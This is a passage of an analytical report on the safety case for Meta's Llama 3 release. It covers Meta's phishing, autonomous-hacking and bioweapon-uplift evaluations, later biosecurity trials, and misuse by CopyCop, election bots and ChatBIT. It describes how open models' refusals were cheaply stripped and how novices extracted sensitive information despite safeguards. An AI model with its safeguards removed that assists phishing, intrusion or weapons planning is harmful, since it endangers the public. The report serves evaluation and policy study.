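The judge rated 14% of the largest Llama's attempts successful, compared with 24% for the 70-billion-parameter version. It seems unlikely that the smaller model was so much more persuasive. The judge and the victim were both copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the blogger thezvi suspected that this favoured it. Four people also graded ten conversations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the largest Llama an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90.

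No real person received any of these messages, so the percentages do not measure how many people Llama would fool. The comparison between models is more useful. The judge found both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, significantly more successful than the largest Llama. OpenAI can close a phisher's account, but Qwen's weights were already public, so a phisher who wanted a model that nobody could switch off had no obvious need for Llama. The comparison with Qwen is therefore better evidence than the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo that releasing Llama added little risk.

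Wan and colleagues also tested whether the two larger Llama models could attack a computer by themselves. The simulation followed the steps of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Each model issued commands and used the results to choose its next step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 by the largest. Both were good at identifying what was running on the target, but neither broke in.

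Llama did best at finding and exploiting flaws in very small programs, where the largest version beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20%. Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress, since these programs are far simpler than real software. But they had simply given each model the problem and taken its answer. In Google's Project Naptime, models that were given tools and allowed to work in several steps had already scored up to 20 times higher on the previous version of Meta's tests. Wan and colleagues cited this result but left such methods, along with fine-tuning, to future work. Meta therefore had good reason to know that a determined user could get higher scores than it had.

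### The chemical and biological weapons test

Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run calculations and look things up in hundreds of scientific papers.

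Specialists scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts give separate opinions and then revise them after seeing the others'. Meta found no significant difference between teams with and without Llama, either overall or within each of the two model sizes or the chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

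Giving the teams extra tools made this a more demanding test of Llama than a plain chat window. Meta said a preliminary study had confirmed that the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the smallest effect the study could have detected. Readers therefore could not tell whether the two groups had performed almost identically or whether Llama's teams had done somewhat better in a small, noisy study. The separate comparisons add little reassurance, because splitting a sample makes real differences harder to find.

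Other tests from that period had similar results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model from summer 2023 and some without. The plans did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.64). A small study of GPT-4 also found no significant effect. Meta's conclusion was therefore consistent with the evidence available in July 2024, though small studies tend to miss moderate effects.

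Later work was less reassuring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) tested three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance on laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. They argued that flawed safety assessments had created a false sense of security. Accurate answers don't prove uplift, because a person might have found the information elsewhere, but they do show that the model could provide more of this information than Meta's result might suggest.

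Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices using newer models did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Those models were stronger than Llama 3, so the finding does not overturn Meta's result, but Meta's result should not be applied to later models.

### Whether Meta tested the version attackers would have

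A company that hosts a model can reasonably test it with its safeguards on, because its users will meet those safeguards, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove them. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center for AI Policy complained that, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the safest version of the model. It noted that researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI abilities, said his team had removed Llama 3 70B's safeguards in minutes for 50 cents.

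This matters most in a test of uplift. If a team asks Llama for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, the team has only the internet, like the control team, and the two will probably write equally good plans. The study would then find no uplift even if the model contained a lot of useful information. It would have measured how well the refusals worked, and an attacker could have removed those for less than the price of a meal.

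Joshua Saxe, who led the cybersecurity work at Meta, replied to Ladish that he respected the concerns and that Meta "showed our work" by publishing its tests and a paper about them. That paper answers part of the criticism. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama, which follow instructions but have not learned to refuse, so that they could measure the model's ability separately from its safety training. Participants in the hacking study had an "unmoderated" 405-billion-parameter model. The paper does not define "unmoderated", but the word implies that Meta had removed at least some of the safeguards.

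| Test | Version of Llama 3 that Meta used | Fine-tuned for the harmful task? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with human participants | "Unmoderated" | No |
| Phishing | Helpful-only | No |
| Autonomous attack | No added filters; refusal training unclear | No |
| Chemical and biological planning | Not stated | Not reported |

The Center for AI Policy was therefore wrong about at least the phishing test and probably about the hacking study. Its complaint about the biological weapons test is still valid, because Meta did not report whether the model in that test could refuse. Specialists running six-hour sessions would presumably have noticed constant refusals, and Meta clearly knew how to make a version that didn't refuse. But this test had the most at stake, and Meta could have reported which version it used in one sentence of the paper.

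Saxe's reply did not address fine-tuning on the harmful task itself. A spammer could fine-tune Llama on successful phishing emails, or a criminal group could use hacking exercises, and Meta's tests did not measure how well either model would perform. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a comparison of companies' testing, recommends using a helpful-only model with good tools, allowing several attempts at a task where appropriate, and fine-tuning, preferably on similar tasks. It ranked Meta well behind Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of everyone else, and called Meta's efforts to bring out its models' full abilities "very poor".

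Meta's competitors had some of the same faults. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* was surprised that tests for dangerous capabilities still did not normally include fine-tuning the model for the task, almost three years after his team had called this essential. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argued that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, which most leading companies were not doing. But leaving out fine-tuning was more serious at Meta. OpenAI could watch how customers fine-tuned its models and shut down an obviously malicious version, while Meta would permanently lose that ability by publishing Llama 3.

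Removing the safeguards matters more as models improve. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* reports later tests in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that dangerous abilities increased with model size.

Even so, poor tests do not make the release reckless. The blogger thezvi, who made many of these criticisms, was more than 99% confident that the largest Llama was safe enough to publish. He based this on what people already knew about models as capable as GPT-4, which millions had used for over a year. He thought Meta's tests might have missed a danger if there had been one. Meta could reasonably rely on the same knowledge in July 2024, but it could also have run the missing tests cheaply, since it cost outsiders little to remove the safeguards. Meta has since tested a model without safeguards,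 and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says those tests could not rule out a "high risk" in chemistry and biology.

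## The objections to publishing Llama 3

Most prominent critics of the Llama 3.1 release in July 2024 objected to Meta's policy, because they expected Meta to keep publishing stronger models until one was dangerous. None appears to have claimed that month that Llama 3.1 itself could cause a catastrophe. Critics often talked about open models in general, so their warnings about Llama's successors are easy to mistake for warnings about Llama 3.1. The table shows the views people stated in the days after the release on 23 July.

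| Person | On Llama 3.1 itself | On publishing weights more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research | Asked whether the release was good for the world | Stressed that nobody can undo a release |
| Andrea Miotti, Control AI | Made no specific claim | Warned of catastrophic outcomes |
| Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, Future of Life Institute | Made no specific claim | Expected authoritarian states to exploit such models |
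| Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger thezvi | Over 99% confident it was safe enough | Objected to Meta's plan to keep publishing |
| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | Praised the release | Warned that a release like it would soon be irresponsible |
| Lennart Heim, RAND | Thought the release beneficial | Rejected Meta's argument about theft |
| Dean Ball, policy writer | Welcomed the release | Opposed restrictions on open models |

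### Whether anyone thought Llama 3.1 was too dangerous

According to thezvi, who collected reactions at the time, Ladish said that most real attacks he had seen used GPT-4, because attackers want the best model available. But GPT-4 often refuses their requests. He thought the largest Llama might be the first open model that attackers preferred to a hosted one, since it was nearly as capable and they could fine-tune it for anything. His concern was crime, and he was tentative about it. When somebody asked what would be wrong with a version without safety training, he replied, "Idk we'll see".

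Miotti's warning was broader. He told TIME that Zuckerberg's letter was part of a trend of executives refusing to take responsibility for damage their technology might cause, "including catastrophic outcomes", but he did not claim that Llama 3.1 would cause such an outcome. ITPro's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 promises to compete with closed source competition* quoted another critic who called open-source AI "unregulated and unmanageable", also a general complaint about open models.

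Some earlier proposals would have stopped the release. Ball pointed out that a report for the US State Department by the consultancy Gladstone AI had wanted to make publishing a model like this a felony, and that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had once proposed what amounted to a ban on open models well below Llama 3.1's level. He thought such groups now looked "a bit silly". Others replied that few of the people worried about AI safety had ever considered models as capable as GPT-4 catastrophic.

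By July 2024 the main proposals set higher thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's proposed safety law, SB 1047, would have applied from 10<sup>26</sup>, more than two and a half times as many. The Center for AI Policy, which had harshly criticised Meta's testing, used the same threshold for full licensing in its draft law. That draft would have required Meta to register Llama 3.1 in advance and run basic tests, but not to get a full licence.

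### Accepting the model but not the policy

Mowshowitz expected some spam and phishing from Llama 3.1, mostly from its smaller versions because they were cheaper to run, but no harm serious enough to justify stopping the release. He would have called the release good overall if Zuckerberg had said that Meta would eventually stop publishing its models. In April, Zuckerberg had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he might keep a model closed. In his July letter, he instead presented openness as the answer to nearly every problem, and Mowshowitz was "dismayed".

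He therefore judged the decision separately from the reasoning behind it. Meta had published a harmless model, but he saw no sign that it had done so because the model was harmless. If a company publishes whatever it builds, its decisions will be right only until it builds something dangerous. Critch held a similar view but was more enthusiastic. He had been looking forward to the release and stressed the importance of openness.

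Ball anticipated this argument. He predicted that critics would always say the next generation was the truly dangerous one. He thought people who had called for restrictions on models like Llama 3.1 had lost credibility, and that governments should not base policy on their guesses. He also expected large benefits from the release, including competition between cloud companies to run the model cheaply and the first chance for outside researchers to study the inside of a leading model.

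Ball's complaint applies fairly to anyone who had wanted to ban models of this size, but not to Mowshowitz or Critch, who had not predicted any disaster from Llama 3.1. They could consistently say that this model was fine to release and that Meta needed a rule for deciding when a later one would not be.

### What it means that a release cannot be undone

A company can correct a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, so it needs to be more certain that a model is safe before publishing it than before hosting it. Users can also cheaply remove the safety training, so the company has to judge a published model by the worst thing it can do without that training.

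The fact that a release cannot be undone matters only if the model is dangerous, however. It also matters less once people can download a better model, because recalling the older one would then protect almost nobody. This objection is strongest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, and critics mostly agreed that Llama 3.1 was not that model.

People can learn of a dangerous ability from closed models before open models have it. The US government's report on open weights uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. The largest Llama 3 model came out about sixteen months after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz felt safe because people already had long experience with a comparable model.

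Experience with hosted models can inform the release of a similar open model only while open models are behind. Zuckerberg did not want Llama to stay behind, and was already predicting that Llama 4 would be the best model in the world. If Meta had succeeded, nobody would have had a year's experience with a similar hosted model before Meta published its own, and Meta would have had to rely on its own tests, which had serious gaps.

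The dispute has continued. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 essay, describes an exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected governments with much stronger closed models to catch any terrorist using an open one. The essay replies that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, and that catching such people would require surveillance of AI users around the world. However, it does not yet support regulating open models.

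### How a published model can improve

A published model can become more capable after its developer has finished testing it. Users can fine-tune it, connect it to other software or use it to train new models. Mowshowitz thought the largest Llama model would probably be used mainly to train new models, and wrote that it is "always worrisome when the main exciting use of X is to make ...".

The first concrete plan for Llama that Mowshowitz saw came from a user who wanted to fine-tune it into a copy of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had become notorious for misbehaving. He took this as a sign that some people would deliberately make the model behave badly as soon as they could.

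A test on release day therefore gives only a lower limit on what a published model may eventually do, and it is hard to estimate how much the model will improve after that. If Zuckerberg was right that such improvement levels off, developers could account for it by fine-tuning the model themselves before release. Improvement also helps people with good intentions, who are far more numerous, but that matters little if a single misuse could kill thousands.

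### Whether Llama helped rival states

Mowshowitz thought the largest effect of the release would be to help America's rivals, especially China. This objection applies as long as Llama is useful, even if it has no dangerous abilities.

The United States restricts exports of advanced processors to China partly to make training strong models harder. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on thousands of these processors, but anyone who downloaded the model needed far fewer to run it. A Chinese company could spend the money it saved by not training a similar model itself on improving its products or on its next model.

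Zuckerberg answered that China would steal closed weights anyway. Miotti told TIME that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Chaudhry, who grew up in Pakistan, worried about people living under authoritarian governments, which he expected to use models like Llama to keep power. He also thought AI-powered hacking and disinformation would do the most damage in countries with weak institutions and little money.

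Publishing Llama 3.1 probably saved Chinese developers time and money without giving them anything they could not have made themselves. Alibaba had already published Qwen 2, and Mowshowitz quoted the entrepreneur Arthur Breitman, who was sure that the Chinese government could produce a model similar to Llama. Saving Chinese developers time and money was still a disadvantage from an American point of view, and it was a better argument against publishing Llama 3.1 than the fear of a catastrophe.

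### What the US government recommended

President Biden had asked for advice on open weights in an executive order of October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, prepared the advice and received 332 public comments. On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta published Llama 3.1, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of the models then available. The advice was about open weights in general, not Llama 3.1 in particular.

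NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and leaving developers alone or actively encouraging openness. To choose between them, it looked at marginal risk. A risk counted as a reason to restrict a model's weights only if it met three conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes it greater than it would be with a closed model.
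- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

Few of the warnings about Llama 3.1 met all three conditions. For example, a spammer could already download Qwen 2, so Llama's ability to write spam would fail the last one. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to publish an unsafe model.

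NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban on publishing weights would have made evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about models by studying their weights. It also would not have stopped other countries from publishing. On national security, NTIA thought that open models could help hostile states avoid the effects of export controls, but also that American models could become the standard in friendly countries. It did not know how much open models would add to military research, and noted that hackers linked to foreign states had already used ChatGPT, a closed system.

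NTIA preferred monitoring because the government would still have the option of restricting later models. It wanted the government to track specific risks, set a threshold for each one and decide in advance how to respond, which is close to what Mowshowitz had wanted from Meta. But NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks. It also recognized that evidence of a dangerous ability might appear only after somebody had published a model with that ability. Monitoring would then be too late for that model, so NTIA wanted the government to test leading closed models first.

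### What was known about biological weapons in 2024

Biology is the most important test of these arguments because a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and defenders might not respond in time. As Miotti put it, a virus can spread and kill in days, while getting a treatment to people can take years.

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people with such weapons more than the internet did. The evidence did not support so strong a claim. OpenAI's 100-person trial of GPT-4 and RAND's study of attack plans had found no significant uplift, but both were too small to rule it out. In March, Walsh (2024) had pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI had measured access to information and RAND had measured the quality of plans. Neither had measured whether anyone could make a weapon.

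Defenders of open models argued that information is only part of what an attacker needs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the attacker also has to make something physical and release it. *Propaganda or Science* made the same point with atomic bombs. The main obstacle to building one is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium, not physics textbooks. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model could remove only that 0.1%.

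However, a novice must both find correct instructions and carry them out, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If those chances were one in five and one in twenty, the overall chance would be one in a hundred. A model that raised the chance of finding instructions to four in five would raise the overall chance to four in a hundred, even though the laboratory work was as hard as before. The defenders' argument holds only if novices have practically no chance of succeeding in the laboratory, or if they can already find the information easily.

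### RAND's case that 2024 models were already dangerous

The claim that was missing in July 2024 appeared in 2025 in a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, who tested Llama 3.1 405B and two hosted models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many safety assessments had assumed that most attackers would fail because they lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed this assumption.

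Brent and McKelvey began with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who made a bomb without scientific training. He relied heavily on online sources, solved problems as they arose and kept detailed notes. They used his case, along with past efforts to document work on viruses, to identify what a person needs for a difficult technical project. They argued that much of this can be put into words, and reported that the three models gave accurate guidance on producing a known virus from synthetic DNA.

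Their conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. They had no comparison group using only the internet. Nobody tried the advice in a laboratory either, although *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, remarks that what a person can do there is what matters. A researcher who knows the subject can also ask better questions than a novice and notice wrong answers. Breivik's case shows that one determined amateur succeeded in making explosives, not a virus, and it doesn't show how many others failed.

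The paper is also weak evidence against publishing Llama in particular, because two hosted models gave the same kind of help. However, their developers could still correct those models.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) agreed with RAND in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Drawing on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, they argued that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor defence.

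### Two trials with different answers

Two studies published in 2026 measured uplift directly, by comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
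| Models | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others, with GPT-5 added near the end | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described an eight-week randomized trial in a real laboratory. Participants were given tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The language models ran without the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous answers.

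Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (p = 0.759). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively. The people with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps at a higher rate than those without. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

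So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one fits the results at least as well as no effect.

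Zhang and colleagues gave participants eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Their estimate was 4.16, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, so even the bottom of the range was slightly above the top of the laboratory range. Participants with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the models' safeguards.

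The two results are compatible because the studies tested different skills. On a computer, a novice can submit a model's answer without fully understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so much of the uplift probably came from the models doing the work. In a laboratory, the novice has to choose the right materials, handle them properly and recognise when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

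Lack of manual skill only partly explains the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. In the trial, more than half the people without a model managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder for beginners. These findings support Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge and make the trial a poor guide to what newer models could do.

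The trials are more reassuring about Llama 3.1. The laboratory trial excluded it, and the models that Zhang and colleagues name all came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those models were newer and generally stronger, so if they gave novices little help in a laboratory, Llama 3.1 would probably give less. But neither study tested a model fine-tuned on biology, or gave models to trained biologists, who could make better use of the advice.

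Developers of new models face a further difficulty because the models already available keep improving. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used each model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but the trial had no group using only the internet, and Reflection acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant. A comparison with Kimi can show whether Beam adds to the existing risk, but not how large that risk has become.

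## How Llama 3 was used after its release

The best-documented misuse of Llama 3 is by CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that probably used altered copies of a small Llama 3 model to rewrite articles. Most other well-known cases involved an older Llama model or one whose version is unknown. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack or major cyber incident to Llama 3, and the attacks with open models that drew attention in 2026 involved newer models. Researchers, companies and governments have also used Llama 3 for many legitimate purposes, although much of the evidence of how widely they use it comes from Meta.

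| Case | Was it Llama 3? | What the model did | Would another model have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2024–25 | Probably, the 8-billion-parameter version | Rewrote news to fill fake websites | Yes |
| Political bots on X, 2024 | Possibly | Replied to other users' posts | Yes, the bots started with ChatGPT |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | No, an older Llama | Answered military questions | Yes |
| Chinese monitoring tool, 2025 | Unknown version of Llama | Analysed social media posts | Probably |
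| Sexual roleplay servers, 2025 | Possibly, on one server | Wrote stories, some about children | Yes, other servers used other models |

### CopyCop's fake newspapers

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, publishes pro-Russian stories on websites that pose as local newspapers. Researchers attribute the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. In October 2024 The Washington Post described more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. They showed an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paying Dougan. He denied any connection and said the documents must be fabricated.

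Dougan was using AI to translate and slant Russian news by 2023, before Llama 3 existed, and told a colleague that the quality was "superlative". In spring 2024 his sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems. He lobbied for a server that could generate text without them, and the GRU helped pay for one, which started running that summer. The US Treasury later said that the Moscow institute behind the server wanted to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block its work. Clint Watts of Microsoft told the Post that Dougan was also less likely to be caught if he did more of the work in-house.

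Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified two models that CopyCop had probably used. Both were copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that outsiders had altered to stop them refusing requests. Recorded Future had only indirect evidence, and looked for popular uncensored models that roughly fitted three clues. Dougan had told a Moscow audience about an "uncensored" Llama, and one of his sites had published a chatbot's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Television footage had also shown him with a script for Ollama, a free program that runs models on a user's own machine.

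The report calls the underlying model Llama 3.1 in one place, but both of the altered copies CopyCop may have used were built on the original Llama 3 from April 2024. CopyCop very likely used some version of Llama, and probably Llama 3, but naming the specific altered copy is closer to a guess.

By September 2025, CopyCop had set up more than 300 websites that year, including at least 141 that posed as French news outlets. It had also started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. It used Llama mainly to produce filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, Recorded Future found only six that had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 only republished news rewritten by a language model, which made them look like working newspapers until CopyCop needed them.

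The stories that spread widely relied on forged documents, staged interviews and deepfake videos, which Llama 3 could not make because it only produced text. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that CopyCop's new AI-written articles got little or no attention on social media, and that people had probably written its more targeted stories.

The Post's article linked the new server to a jump in the network's views, from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million by October. But the October figure is a running total since September 2023. If the May figure is too, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, only a small increase. The count also includes views of videos. One fake video about the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz, which researchers thought probably came from the network, got nearly 5 million views in a day.

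Recorded Future still considered CopyCop unusually influential for a Russian network, because its stories regularly spread across several platforms and sometimes entered mainstream politics. But it called the improvements in the network's methods, including the use of Llama, "marginal". The altered model also made embarrassing mistakes. One site published the model's reply that the article it had been asked to rewrite was unclear, and replies like this helped researchers recognise the sites. Recorded Future suggested that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions.

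In January 2025, Dougan complained that no models were very good for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model.

Almost any small open-weight model could have rewritten news articles for Dougan. The French company Mistral had published one in September 2023, and uncensored versions of it were easy to find. Because so many other developers had also released their weights, withholding Llama 3 alone would have done little to stop CopyCop. If every developer had withheld its weights, though, Dougan would have stayed dependent on companies that could cut him off.

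CopyCop has carried on since. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub has published a study of its stories about Hungary's 2026 election.

### Bots that switched from ChatGPT

A second political campaign switched from a hosted model to an uncensored one. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that posed as American conservatives and replied to real users' posts about elections. Many of the accounts revealed that they were automated. One told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was a language model trained by OpenAI and offered to help, according to Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*.

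Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reported that the operators switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. One of CopyCop's two likely models was also a Dolphin model, but the name alone does not show that a model was based on Llama 3. Dolphin is a series of uncensored models built from several open-weight models, including Mistral's.

Few people engaged with the bots' posts. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. The operators had already been using ChatGPT to write the same kind of reply, so the main advantages of Dolphin were that it had fewer restrictions and didn't depend on OpenAI.

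### ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had turned a Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were part of the army's main research academy, described the chatbot in a paper. They had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions, and hoped later to use it in planning, training and command. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and it is unclear from the paper whether anyone had put it into service.

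ChatBIT was not built on Llama 3. It had 13 billion parameters, and Meta never released a Llama 3 model of that size. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also dates the ChatBIT paper to March 2024, a month before the first Llama 3 models came out, although Reuters dates it to June.

The older model was more likely the first Llama than Llama 2, although both accounts mention Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but say that Meta released it in February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung also mentions Llama 2, but the research paper and the training set of one trillion tokens he describes are those of the first Llama.

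Reports of ChatBIT's abilities also need correcting. Reuters wrote that it outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from Vicuna, another chatbot built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama. Vicuna's developers claimed it had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, which they used as the judge. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue ought to do well on such a test, and a high score does not show that an intelligence officer would find the model useful.

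Cheung found several other Chinese military projects that used Llama 2. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that this improved their simulation's reward score by about 25–31%. Researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to control simulated forces. These were experiments, so Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* exaggerated by stating in its headline that China's military "makes full use" of Llama 2.

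Cheung's article cites a paper about policing that came out in June 2024, a month before Meta released Llama 3.1. The paper therefore isn't evidence that Chinese security researchers had already adapted Llama 3.1, although the passage citing it could give that impression.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized" and broke its use policy. The policy banned military applications, but Meta could not enforce it. Meta also told Gizmodo that the role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant because Chinese companies were releasing their own open models just as fast. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's training records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved.

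Meta's answer is convincing about ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that opposed Meta's plan to keep publishing stronger models, agreed that this case was not especially worrying. It pointed out that DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most tests. But it wrote that the Chinese military had "deployed" a Llama-based model, which Reuters had not established.

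### Meta's offer to the American military

Within days of the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. He wrote that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, but he gave no measurements of the time saved.

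The clearest example of a military adaptation of Llama 3 is Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI made by fine-tuning the model. It can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what ChatBIT's developers had done without permission.

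In September 2025 Meta also offered the models to American allies. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) argued that wide use of Llama would help keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Whether these uses count as benefits depends partly on one's view of the military, but Meta did choose to permit them.

### A monitoring tool that OpenAI found

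In February 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. The users had been using ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug its code. They claimed to have used the tool to send reports about protests to Chinese security services. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) said that models from other developers powered the tool.

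Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* reports that the surveillance tool ran on Llama. eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”* more cautiously describes Llama as one of the tools involved in developing the code, and adds that Meta had not confirmed this. Neither article gives a version, so the case cannot count as confirmed misuse of Llama 3. Sorting posts by topic is also an ordinary task for a language model, and Chinese companies had published several models that could do it.

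### Fraud, malware and unprotected servers

No well-documented fraud case has been traced to Llama 3. The best-known examples of malware that calls an open-weight model used models other than Llama 3. LameHug, which Ukraine's government computer security team described in July 2025, used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to write its commands. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype by researchers at New York University, used an open-weight model from OpenAI. These cases show that software can use an open model in an attack, but they are not evidence of harm from Llama 3.

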